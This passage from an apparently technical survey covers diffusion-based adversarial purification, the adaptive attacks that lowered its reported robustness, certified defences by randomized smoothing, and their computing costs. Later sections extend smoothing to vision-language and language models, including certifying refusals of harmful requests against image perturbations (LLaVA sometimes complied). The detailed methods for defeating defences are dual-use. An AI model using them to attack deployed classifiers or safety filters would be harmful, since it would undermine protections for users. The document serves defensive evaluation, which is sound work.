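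d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) = −½ g(t)² · E ‖∇log pₜ − ∇log qₜ‖² ≤ 0

g(t) sets how fast the process adds noise, and the average is over pₜ. With enough noise, the attacked images look statistically like clean ones, so a reverse process trained on clean images should turn them into clean images. Too much noise would destroy the object, so t* has to be a compromise.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. For a single image and its attacked version, the divergence after adding noise is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8 levels has an L2 size of 1.74, about ten times the noise level of 0.17, so the divergence is still about 52. The purifier's input therefore still contains nearly all the information in the perturbation, even though the noise makes it hard to see, and an observer who knew both images could tell almost without error which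 one a noisy copy came from.

A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Like DiffSmooth's similar bound, this bound is never smaller than the distance before purification, so it cannot show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence, on 512 random images from each dataset. The main attack was AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over 20 runs of the purifier.

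On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, DiffPure with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 kept 70.6% accuracy. The best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data kept 65.2%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, DiffPure kept between 40.9% and 44.4%, depending on the classifier. It also kept 55.0% on CIFAR-10 under StAdv, the attack that shifts pixels, while a network trained against L∞ changes kept only 4.8%.

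Nie and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients, and DiffPure kept 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took this as evidence that the defence did not work simply by obscuring gradients, since gradient-free attacks often do better than gradient-based ones against defences that do. But the result could also mean that both attacks were weak.

### Why testing a purifier is difficult

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) gives three reasons why attacks on diffusion purifiers tend to underperform. Each reverse step runs a network with tens of layers, so a full purification amounts to a network thousands of layers deep, and gradients can vanish or explode. Storing the intermediate values needed for exact gradients takes too much memory. And because the purifier draws fresh noise on every run, each run gives a different gradient.

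Evaluators therefore used approximations. Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards along the path instead of storing the path. This gives exact gradients in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

A cruder approximation, BPDA, treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works reasonably well for blurring or JPEG compression, which preserve most of the image. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradients don't match what the purifier does. DiffPure keeps 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, 11 points more than under Nie and colleagues' own attack.

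Errors in the gradients usually make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attack searches in the wrong direction.

### Better gradients, lower accuracy

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the purification process. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a simple repeated gradient attack, averaged over many runs. Under the same L∞ limit of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, this reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% using the adjoint method. AutoAttack, the standard attack, reduced it only to 63.6%, so it was weaker than PGD against this random defence, although it is stronger against ordinary networks.

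The same study also tested GDMP, a purifier that steers each reverse step towards the input image to preserve its content. GDMP's accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with the better gradients. The same purifier kept 38.4% without steering. Steering made it less robust, apparently because preserving more of the input also preserves more of the perturbation. A variant that steered by a measure of visual similarity had the best standard accuracy, 93.8%, but kept only 6.9% under attack.

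Kang and colleagues then computed gradients through the full process by recomputing it one segment at a time. They also added an objective at intermediate steps so that the attack did not rely entirely on a signal from the end of the process.

| Dataset, limit and classifier | Nie and colleagues | Lee and Kim | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8 levels, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 70.6 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
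| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8 levels, Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5, Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4 levels, ResNet-50 | 40.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 |

*DiffPure's accuracy under attack, in percent, in three successive evaluations. Lee and Kim's column shows their PGD attack.*

The L2 rows show the risk of relying on a single evaluation. DiffPure had no apparent drop in Lee and Kim's test at L2 0.5, but lost 10 to 15 points in the next one. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim ran 20 attack steps instead of 200, which may explain why their figure is close to the original.

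A year later, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured 45.8% robust accuracy for the larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, using exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 runs per gradient. Doubling either the steps or the runs did not lower the result further. Three groups using different methods had now measured about 45% to 47% at this attack limit for at least one of the two classifiers.

### Scoring a random defence

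A classifier behind a randomized purifier may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In most early evaluations, researchers purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the label was right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If each run is independently right with probability 0.9, a single-run test will show 90% accuracy, but the chance that ten runs are all right is only 35%.

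Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, make the same objection and also correct errors they found in earlier gradient code. They score DiffPure under a worst-case rule, which counts an image as lost if any run gives a wrong label, and a majority rule, which counts it as lost only if the most common label is wrong.

| Dataset and classifier | No attack, majority | L∞ attack, worst case | L∞ attack, majority | Low-frequency attack, majority |
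|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 91.0 | 17.2 | 39.5 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 77.0 | 12.1 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.3 | 21.1 | 32.8 | 0.0 |

*DiffPure's accuracy in percent on 256 images per dataset, from Kassis and colleagues. The L∞ limits are 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Scores use ten runs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, except that the low-frequency test on CIFAR-10 uses 128.*

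The worst-case figures combine the effect of the perturbation with the purifier's ordinary unreliability. The rule checks a fresh set of runs at every attack step, for up to 100 steps, and stops at the first failure. On CIFAR-10 that allows up to 1,000 chances for a wrong label, so an image that the purifier spoils by accident on 1% of runs would almost certainly count as lost even if the attack achieved nothing. The 17.2% is a fair estimate of what an attacker with unlimited retries could do, but the majority figure is a better measure of the perturbation's effect.

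Kassis and colleagues also report a single-run figure of 48.1% for DiffPure and compare it with an earlier 62.1%, but the earlier figure is for a fine-tuned version of the purifier. Unmodified DiffPure scored 56.0% in the same source, so the comparable drop is 8 points, not 14. The 48.1% is no lower than the single-run figures of Lee and Kim, Kang and colleagues, or Li and colleagues, although the attack used only ten steps. Much of the further fall to 17.2% must therefore come from the scoring rule.

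The last column of the table uses another kind of perturbation, which changes neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns. Its size is limited by LPIPS, the measure of visual difference, instead of by a limit on each colour value. Random noise disrupts isolated pixel changes more easily than smooth ones, and smooth changes can be larger before a person notices them. DiffPure failed on nearly every image against these perturbations, even with a majority vote. An adversarially trained network placed behind DiffPure did no better, with 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

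Kassis and colleagues explain these failures with a theorem about attacks on the diffusion model itself. The model should return natural images, but it is a neural network, and a perturbation can push it towards natural-looking images of the wrong class. The theorem describes the attacker as optimizing the model's weights, but the weights stay fixed, and only the input and the resulting distribution of purified images change. With that correction, the argument is sound but shows only that training on clean images does not guarantee good behaviour on images chosen to mislead the model.

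### Randomness or removal

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether purification works by removing the perturbation. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers in advance, which would help the attacker little if purification worked that way.

Liu and colleagues compared two purifiers. One adds noise at the start and at every reverse step, as DiffPure does. The other adds noise only at the start and then denoises deterministically. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept a large part. The first also lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew the noise in the reverse steps as well. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly because the attacker cannot predict the noise,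 and that they can be weak at removing perturbations.

They also traced how the classifier's loss changes along different directions. In an adversarially trained network, the loss stays fairly flat in every direction. In a diffusion purifier with known noise, it rises steeply in some directions, but those directions differ from run to run. An attacker who averages over many runs finds a compromise direction in which the loss rises much more slowly.

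This account fits an early result of Nie and colleagues. When they replaced random reverse diffusion with a deterministic version, accuracy under attack dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%. Using better gradients, Li and colleagues measured a far smaller difference, with 45.8% for random reverse steps and 41.2% for deterministic ones. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore seems to have come from randomness making the test unreliable rather than making the model more robust. The starting noise, which both versions keep, probably provides most of the real protection.

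The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggest that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect a perturbation and seldom restore the original input.

Like DiffPure, randomized smoothing depends on unpredictable noise, and an attacker who knew every draw in advance could tailor a perturbation to them. But a smoothing certificate limits how far a perturbation can move the classifier's average output over all possible draws, even if the attacker knows that average exactly. DiffPure has no such limit and relies on the practical difficulty of finding a perturbation that works on most draws.

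### Training the purifier on attacks

One reply to these results is to train the diffusion model to remove perturbations as well as noise. Li and colleagues do this in ADBM, short for Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model. During training, they add a perturbation a to the clean image before the Gaussian noise z, and the network learns to predict both together:

L = E ‖ ẑ − (z + cₜ a) ‖²

Here ẑ is the network's prediction, and cₜ is a weight that falls to zero as the timestep does. The input contains the whole perturbation at the timestep where purification starts and a shrinking share of it at lower timesteps, so the network learns a path from the noisy attacked image to the clean one. The perturbations come from attacks on the frozen classifier, and the fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

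| System | No attack | L∞, 8 levels | L1, 12 | L2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet-70-16, from Li and colleagues. Both purifiers use five deterministic reverse steps. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.*

ADBM gains 5.5 points under the L∞ limit, the kind of attack it trained on, and 2.5 to 5.3 points under the others. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 2 points, so the gains are real on average but modest. Adversarial training is still much more robust than purification under the L∞ limit, but much less robust under the others. The best remaining argument for purification is that purification's robustness is not tied to one type of small change to the input.

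Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffPure in a similar way, after reshaping the perturbations to look more like Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 56.0% to 62.1%, and from 48.9% to 55.8% under a stronger version of the attack. On ImageNet, accuracy under the stronger attack barely rose, from 35.3% to 35.8%.

Lee and Kim instead repeated purification eight times with gradually more noise and took a vote over ten runs. Their system kept 55.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, but adversarial training kept 66.0% under a similar attack. One adversarially trained classifier kept 69.0% by itself but 58.2% behind a diffusion purifier, although Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two helped.

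Claims of much larger gains have not held up. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues found that the standard code had left out gradients through the guidance, the only route from the input to the output. With those gradients included, accuracy fell to 25.8% under the majority rule and 2.7% under the worst-case rule.

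### Evaluations in 2026

*TARO* (2026) also reports the low-frequency result, with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack for both DiffPure with an EDM diffusion model and one-step denoising. *TARO*'s own purifier was much more robust, including against perturbations made for DiffPure. But its developers ran those tests themselves, and several earlier purifiers also looked strong until someone else attacked them.

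DiffPure still does well when the attacker ignores it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tested it on AutoAttack images made without passing gradients through the purifier, and it restored much of the classifier's accuracy. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues had measured 89.6% accuracy, almost the same as with no attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Li and colleagues tried four attacks that did not use the purifier's internals, and accuracy with DiffPure averaged 92.2%. Purification may therefore stop an attacker who does not know about it or cannot obtain the models. These figures are not comparable to results under adaptive attacks.

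Against an informed attacker, the best current estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels are about 45% for a single run and 39% for a majority vote over ten runs. On ImageNet at 4 levels, the estimate is about 30% for a majority vote over eight runs. Accuracy under low-frequency changes is close to zero on both datasets. All of these figures are upper limits that a better attack could lower. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the early figures as overestimates and notes the concern that randomness masks gradients.

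### Certificates under the same attacks

None of these attacks breaks a smoothing certificate, because the certificate is valid however badly the denoiser performs. A purifier that fails under attack can therefore still be part of a certified system. Kassis and colleagues exclude certified systems from their tests, on the grounds that the guarantees cover only small L2 changes and need thousands of samples per image.

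The vote and the bound provide the protection, not the diffusion model. *TARO* reports 0.0% for one-step denoising with the same kind of denoiser that DDS uses, but without a certificate and against changes with no L2 limit. A small vote adds very little protection. If ten runs at σ = 0.17 all agree, the lower confidence bound on pA at α = 0.001 is 0.501, which certifies a radius of about 0.0005.

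Conversely, the usual certificates cover few of the perturbations in these tests. An attack that may change every colour value in a 224 by 224 ImageNet image by 4 levels can produce an L2 change of about 6.1. The largest radius in the ImageNet tables above is 3.0, and a certified radius of 0.5 is less than a tenth of what the attack can reach.

On CIFAR-10, certified and empirical results can be compared because a certified radius of 2.0 covers every change of up to 8 levels per value. DiffSmooth certifies 22.0% of images at that radius, well below DiffPure's 39% accuracy under attack with a majority vote. However, apart from the sampling's small failure probability, no future attack within the 8-level limit can lower DiffSmooth's figure.

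At an L2 radius of 0.5, the accuracy of certified systems now roughly matches DiffPure's accuracy under attack. Kang and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 64.1% and 70.3% with their two classifiers. At the same radius, DDS certifies 63.0%, and APNDC, the diffusion classifier for noisy images, certifies 70.7%. Gaps of a point or two are not meaningful because the classifiers and test images differ. Better attacks can only lower the DiffPure figures, while the certified figures are already lower bounds.

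## What certification costs

DDS lets the defender skip training, but each certificate takes thousands of runs through a large diffusion model. Training would only have to be done once, whereas these runs are repeated for every image. Certifying a whole test set can therefore take months of computing. Returning a label without a radius takes far less computation.

### Training the denoiser

Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet denoiser on squared error in about 9 hours, using four V100 GPUs. Fine-tuning it on the stability loss took another 36 to 42 hours, depending on the classifier. With ResNet-50, the total is about 8.5 GPU-days (days of work for one GPU) per noise level, or 26 for the three usual levels. Cohen and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-days per level to train a ResNet-50 on noisy images, though they used different GPUs. A custom denoiser therefore saves little training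 compute.

The denoiser accounted for most of the training time. One pass through ImageNet took 6,320 seconds without a classifier and 7,620 seconds with ResNet-50 attached. At the slower speed, the 600 passes of stability training that worked best on CIFAR-10 would have taken 53 days on the same four GPUs.

On CIFAR-10, stability training from scratch took between 10 and 26 hours on one P100 card, depending on the denoiser's design. Salman and colleagues tried six learning-rate schedules and reported the best results. If they ran all six with all three designs, the search took about 340 hours per noise level.

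DDS avoids this computation by using a diffusion model that someone else has already trained. Fine-tuning either the classifier or the diffusion model requires some further training, from about 8 GPU-days per noise level for FT-CADIS to 32 for the diffusion model.

### Certifying one image

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues ran 825 noisy copies a second through the diffusion model and the ViT classifier on an A100 GPU. At that rate, the 100,000 copies they used for each image took about two minutes.

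Certification is slower on ImageNet because the diffusion model and the images are larger. The DiffSmooth paper, by Zhang and colleagues, reports timings for 10,000 noisy copies of one image on an RTX A6000 card. Denoising took 553 seconds and classification with ResNet-50 took 11, so a faster classifier would save almost no time.

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for DDS on ImageNet, using an A100 and a batch size of 32. If each of the 10,000 noisy copies took 1.5 seconds of computing, one certificate would take over four hours, about 27 times the 9.4 minutes that Zhang and colleagues measured on an A6000. The figure is more likely the time for a whole batch, since every image in a batch has to wait for the batch to finish. In that case, 10,000 copies take about 8 minutes, close to the A6000 measurement. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive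 Denoising* also supports this reading. It reports 3 minutes 52 seconds for DDS with a smaller classifier on an A800, a GPU similar to the A100.

| System | Denoiser calls per copy | Classifier calls per copy | Time on A800 | Time on A6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 0 | 1 | 6 s | not listed |
| DDS | 1 | 1 | 3 min 52 s | 9 min 24 s |
| DiffSmooth, 5 local samples | 1 | 5 | 4 min 41 s | 10 min 8 s |
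| DiffSmooth, 21 local samples | 1 | 21 | not listed | 12 min 56 s |
| DensePure, 5 steps, 1 vote | 5 | 1 | 17 min 8 s | not listed |
| DensePure, 5 steps, 5 votes | 25 | 5 | 52 min 20 s | not listed |
| DensePure, 10 steps, 40 votes | 400 | 40 | about 14 h | about 61 h |
| Diffusion classifier, 100 timesteps, no early discarding | about 100,000 | 0 | not listed | not listed |

*Cost of certifying one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. A800 times are from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* and A6000 times from Zhang and colleagues, whose DiffSmooth with one local sample stands in for DDS. The 14 and 61 hours are estimates scaled from shorter runs. In the last row, the diffusion model is also the classifier.*

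In the A800 measurements, the denoiser made certification about 30 times slower. A noise-trained ResNet-50 took 80 seconds for 100,000 copies, or about 8 seconds per 10,000, while DDS took 232 seconds for 10,000. At that rate, the extra time DDS takes equals the 12 GPU-days of noise training after roughly 4,600 certificates. The comparison is rough because the cards differ and DDS with a strong classifier certifies more images at small radii.

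DensePure's full settings use 400 diffusion calls per noisy copy, or 4 million per image. Multiplying the A6000 denoising time by 400 gives an estimate of 61 hours. The A800 estimate is lower because running time on that GPU grew more slowly than the number of calls. DensePure made 25 times as many calls as DDS but took only 13.5 times as long.

DiffSmooth's extra classifier calls add little time on ImageNet, about 11 seconds for each additional local sample. On CIFAR-10, denoising 100,000 copies took 90 of the 240 seconds needed for the whole certificate with 21 local samples, so classification took longer than denoising. On ImageNet, BEiT large would also add more time than ResNet-50 does, particularly at 512-by-512 resolution, which Zhang and colleagues say Carlini and colleagues used.

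A diffusion classifier needs 100 million model calls to certify one CIFAR-10 image, one for each combination of ten labels, 1,000 timesteps and 10,000 noisy copies. DDS needs 100,000 calls and DensePure 40 million, both at their usual 100,000 copies. If each call takes as long as in the DiffSmooth test, the diffusion classifier would take about 25 hours per image on an A6000, or about 2.5 hours with 100 timesteps.

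On ImageNet, even the schedule that discards unlikely labels early would require 5.8 million calls per image with 1,000 noisy copies. However, each call takes less compute on the 64-by-64 images Chen and colleagues used.

### Using fewer noisy copies

The simplest way to save time is to draw fewer copies, which also lowers the largest radius that a certificate can reach. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DiffSmooth and BEiT:

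| Noisy copies × local samples | Denoising time | Largest possible radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 21 | 553 s | 3.20σ | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| 2,000 × 5 | 111 s | 2.70σ | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 | 25.7 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 55 s | 2.46σ | 76.2 | 60.6 | 40.3 | 34.3 | none |
| 500 × 20 | 28 s | 2.21σ | 75.0 | 59.6 | 40.3 | 31.9 | none |

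*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, from Zhang and colleagues. Denoising times below 553 seconds are in proportion to the number of copies, and the largest radii assume α = 0.001.*

Denoising a twentieth as many copies lowers certified accuracy by only about 2 points at radius 0.5 and less than 4 at radius 1.0. Someone who cares only about small radii can therefore avoid most of the computation. At radius 2.5, the last two rows have no certificates because 1,000 copies are too few to certify that radius, even with σ = 1.0.

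The saving can be larger still when the target radius is fixed. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires the right label on about 84% of noisy copies, and 40 unanimous votes establish this at α = 0.001. At σ = 0.25, the same radius takes about 300 unanimous votes. But if a defender commits in advance to 40 votes at σ = 0.5, a single dissenting vote prevents certification at that radius.

For a commercial web service, the number of queries may matter more than the denoising time. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies would take as many queries as Salman and colleagues used for all 100 photographs when they tested one denoiser on one service.

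### Returning a label without a radius

A deployed system may need only the smoothed classifier's answer. Carlini and colleagues mention ten noisy copies as an example, but ten are slightly too few for the usual error rate of 0.001. In a two-sided coin-toss test, ten votes would all agree by chance with a probability of 1 in 512, which is above that rate. Eleven are enough, because the probability falls to 1 in 1,024. On the A6000, DDS with ResNet-50 would need about 0.6 seconds to process eleven noisy copies of an ImageNet image.

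An attack can increase the computation needed for an answer even when it cannot change the answer. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement, a perturbation of size 0.5 could reduce the agreement to 63%. If all the other votes went to one other class, the system would need about 160 copies, which take 9 seconds, for an even chance of passing the test. With only eleven copies, it would almost always abstain.

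DDS is closer in speed to uncertified purification than its certification time suggests. One DiffPure run uses 100 to 150 diffusion calls, and with the same number of calls DDS can take a vote over 100 or more noisy copies.

### Evaluating a test set

Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with DDS takes about 14 GPU-days per noise level at the speed Carlini and colleagues report. They did this for four classifiers at three noise levels, which would take about 170 GPU-days if every run were equally fast. Certifying 1,000 ImageNet images would take about 5 GPU-days per noise level if the latency they report is for a batch, or 174 if it is taken literally.

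Certifying the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take 326 GPU-days per noise level at the A6000 speed. DensePure's published ImageNet results cover 500 images at three noise levels. Reproducing them on a single card would take between 2 and 11 years, according to the two estimates in the table above.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops classifiers with deterministic certificates, attributes the field's small test sets, usually at most 1,000 images, to the amount of computing required. Small test sets make comparisons less precise. For a system that certifies 70% of images, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images and 4.6 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as much computing.

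*LipNeXt* also objects that making false certificates rarer would require many more noisy copies. But when the votes are unanimous, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The objection still holds for anyone who needs an absolute guarantee, because sampling cannot reduce the failure probability to zero.

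### Cheaper designs

Replacing the two large models with one smaller network gives the largest measured reduction in certification time. The 90-million-parameter rRCM certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, about 39 times as fast as DDS. An average reduction of 85 times relative to DDS is given in the paper's introduction, but the paper's timings do not support it. The figure may refer to diffusion-based methods in general, since the average speed-up over DDS, one-vote DensePure and DiffSmooth with five local samples is about 86 times. The speed-up is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where rRCM takes 16 seconds and DDS takes 52.

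rRCM shifts the expense to training. In each of its roughly 1,900 pretraining passes through ImageNet, every image went through the network four times, twice with gradients. If a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward one, pretraining the smaller model would take roughly 140 GPU-days at the measured A800 speed. Each certificate saves 226 seconds compared with DDS, so pretraining would pay for itself after about 50,000 certificates, before counting the later training with labels.

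Consistency models save no denoiser calls compared with DDS, since they also need one per noisy copy.

*Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* reduces the number of copies instead. Ordinary certification fixes that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the votes look good would invalidate the confidence bound. This method uses an E-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever sampling stops. It also uses a small model to predict a suitable starting point for each image. The paper reports a 20-fold reduction in copies. If that carried over to DDS on ImageNet, a certificate would take about 28 seconds on the A6000 instead of 564. Certifying the largest radii would still require many copies, so most of the saving probably comes from images and targets that need fewer.

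*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the network runs. It approximates the spread of the classifier's output probabilities under noise with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws samples from it. For K labels and N draws, the stated amount of computation grows as K + N. Ordinary smoothing requires nC + N, where n is the number of noisy copies and C is the computation for one run of the network. The first formula leaves out the computation needed to get the network's output, which presumably takes at least one run.

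This method's certificate depends on an assumption about the network's outputs, which counting actual votes does not require. If the assumption fits poorly, the radius is unreliable, and drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise without correcting the poor fit.

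## Extending the method to large foundation models

Denoised smoothing has four requirements. The defender must be able to query the model thousands of times per input. The model's outputs must fall into discrete classes, so that the defender can count them as votes. The random noise must hide the changes an attacker might make, and a denoiser for that noise must be available. An ImageNet classifier behind a diffusion model meets all four requirements. Large vision-language and language models usually meet the first, since the defender doesn't need their weights. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), for example, describes a smoothing defence for language models that also works with closed ones. The other three requirements are harder for these models to meet.

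### Labels chosen at run time

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship", and CLIP picks the prompt whose vector best matches the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labeled training examples of the classes. Each new set of prompts creates a new classifier, which needs its own certificates.

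Because new prompts leave the image vectors unchanged, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, stored the vectors of all 100,000 noisy copies and reused them. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, certifying an ImageNet image the ordinary way took 67 seconds, while certifying the same image for new prompts took 1.44 seconds. The votes and radii are identical to those of ordinary smoothing, but the stored vectors take up about 205 MB per image and noise level. Replacing them with a fitted normal distribution cut this to 8.4 MB but sometimes made the radii too large. Lowering pA by 1% removed the excess in their tests, although they have no proof that it always will.

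The same method should work with a diffusion model as the denoiser, because the denoised images don't depend on the prompts either. The defender would run the diffusion calls once per image and could then certify new labels with little extra computation. However, a user who tries many prompts on the same stored noise and keeps the largest radius needs a smaller α, since each attempt is another chance of a false certificate.

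Nirala and colleagues used no denoiser, and CLIP's accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased. They also measured their radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides colour values by about 0.27, so a radius of 0.5 is about 0.13 on the usual scale. Nirala and colleagues suggest image preprocessing as a less demanding remedy than retraining, and a denoiser is one form of preprocessing. Jeong and Shin put a diffusion model in front of CLIP's image network for their cascade, but only after fine-tuning that network on ImageNet's fixed labels.

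*Beyond Classification* (2025) keeps the diffusion model and a frozen vision foundation model, and adds a small head for each downstream task. The usual certificate relies on counting votes for each class, so it applies to heads that predict a class but not to heads that predict a continuous quantity, such as depth.

### Sorting open-ended answers

A model that answers in sentences rarely gives the same answer twice, so treating each distinct answer as a class would split the vote among too many classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* adds a judge, usually another language model, that sorts the answers. The judge can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible commands, or group it with answers that mean the same thing. The votes must be independent, so when grouping by meaning, it would be safest to fix a reference answer from a first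 batch and check only whether each later answer matches it.

The judge will sometimes be wrong. Let q be the lower bound on the winning class's share according to the judge, and ε the judge's error rate. If there are two classes and the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the true share is at least

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Random errors move the observed share towards one half, so using q without correction is safe whenever it is above one half.

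This depends on the errors being symmetrical. Suppose 80% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of those harmless, but also 30% of the harmful ones. It errs on only 6% of answers, but the measured harmless share is 86%. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.54 instead of 0.42. A defender who doesn't assume the errors are symmetrical can still treat the model and judge together as the base classifier. The certificate then needs no assumption about errors, but it guarantees only the judge's label.

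The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the judge. Each input paired an image with a harmful request, to test whether the model would keep refusing when someone altered the image. At σ = 0.5 and without a denoiser, the average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. This task is probably easier than recognising an object through the noise, since the harmful request stays readable. For at least one request, LLaVA mostly complied even under random noise, so there was no refusal to certify.

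The paper also estimates how much radius a small sample loses. If pA is mostly above 0.7, the average radius from n copies, as a share of what unlimited copies would give, is roughly

1 − 1.64 z/√n

where z is about 3.29 at α = 0.001. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In the LLaVA tests, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000, as predicted, and took under three seconds on four A100 cards.

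These certificates cover only changes to the image, with the text held fixed. The smoothed system also returns only a verdict, so an operator still has to decide which answer to show the user.

### Noise for words

A defender can add Gaussian noise to an image's colour values but not directly to words, because words aren't numbers. The defender could instead add noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but closed models don't give access to these vectors, and replacing a single word can change its vector a lot. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also rejects Gaussian noise for text and randomly removes parts of the input instead.

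The distance has to change along with the noise. For text, the usual measure is the number of words that differ between two inputs of the same length. A certified radius of 2 means that replacing any two words with any others cannot change the answer.

Random masking gives such a certificate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, hide a random selection of words in each copy and take a vote. Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and an attacker has changed d. Whenever all d changed words are hidden, the original and the attacked text produce the same masked copy and therefore the same vote. The probability that at least one changed word stays visible is

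Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The answer cannot change if

p − βΔ > ½

Here p is a lower bound on the correct label's share of the votes, and β is the probability of a correct vote when at least one of the changed words is visible. Setting β to 1 is always safe. An earlier masking method, RanMASK, approximates β with p. This gives larger radii, but the approximation is not strictly a bound, because an attacker can choose the words the model relies on most.

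| Words kept out of 20 | Votes needed to certify one change | Most changes it can certify | Votes needed for that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 2 | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 5 | 95% |

*Requirements for a 20-word text, computed from the condition above with β = 1.*

Masking half the words or fewer certifies nothing, even if every vote is correct. To certify five changes in a 20-word text, the model has to label the text correctly 95% of the time from only two of its words. As with increasing σ, masking more words allows larger radii but leaves the model less information.

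### A language model as its own denoiser

Masked text is as unfamiliar to an ordinary language model as a noisy photograph is to an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore first prompt the model, with a few examples, to fill in the hidden words so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning. The same model then classifies the completed sentence. The certificate is unaffected because the filling-in step uses only the masked copy. This avoids training a denoiser, but each vote requires two model calls instead of one.

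They tested the method with Alpaca, an open language model, on film reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG News). It certified more texts than plain masking at every level from 1% to 10% of words changed. At 5%, which is one word in a 20-word review, the reported gains are 11.5% and 26.3%. These are probably relative gains rather than percentage points, since the paper's other percentages are relative.

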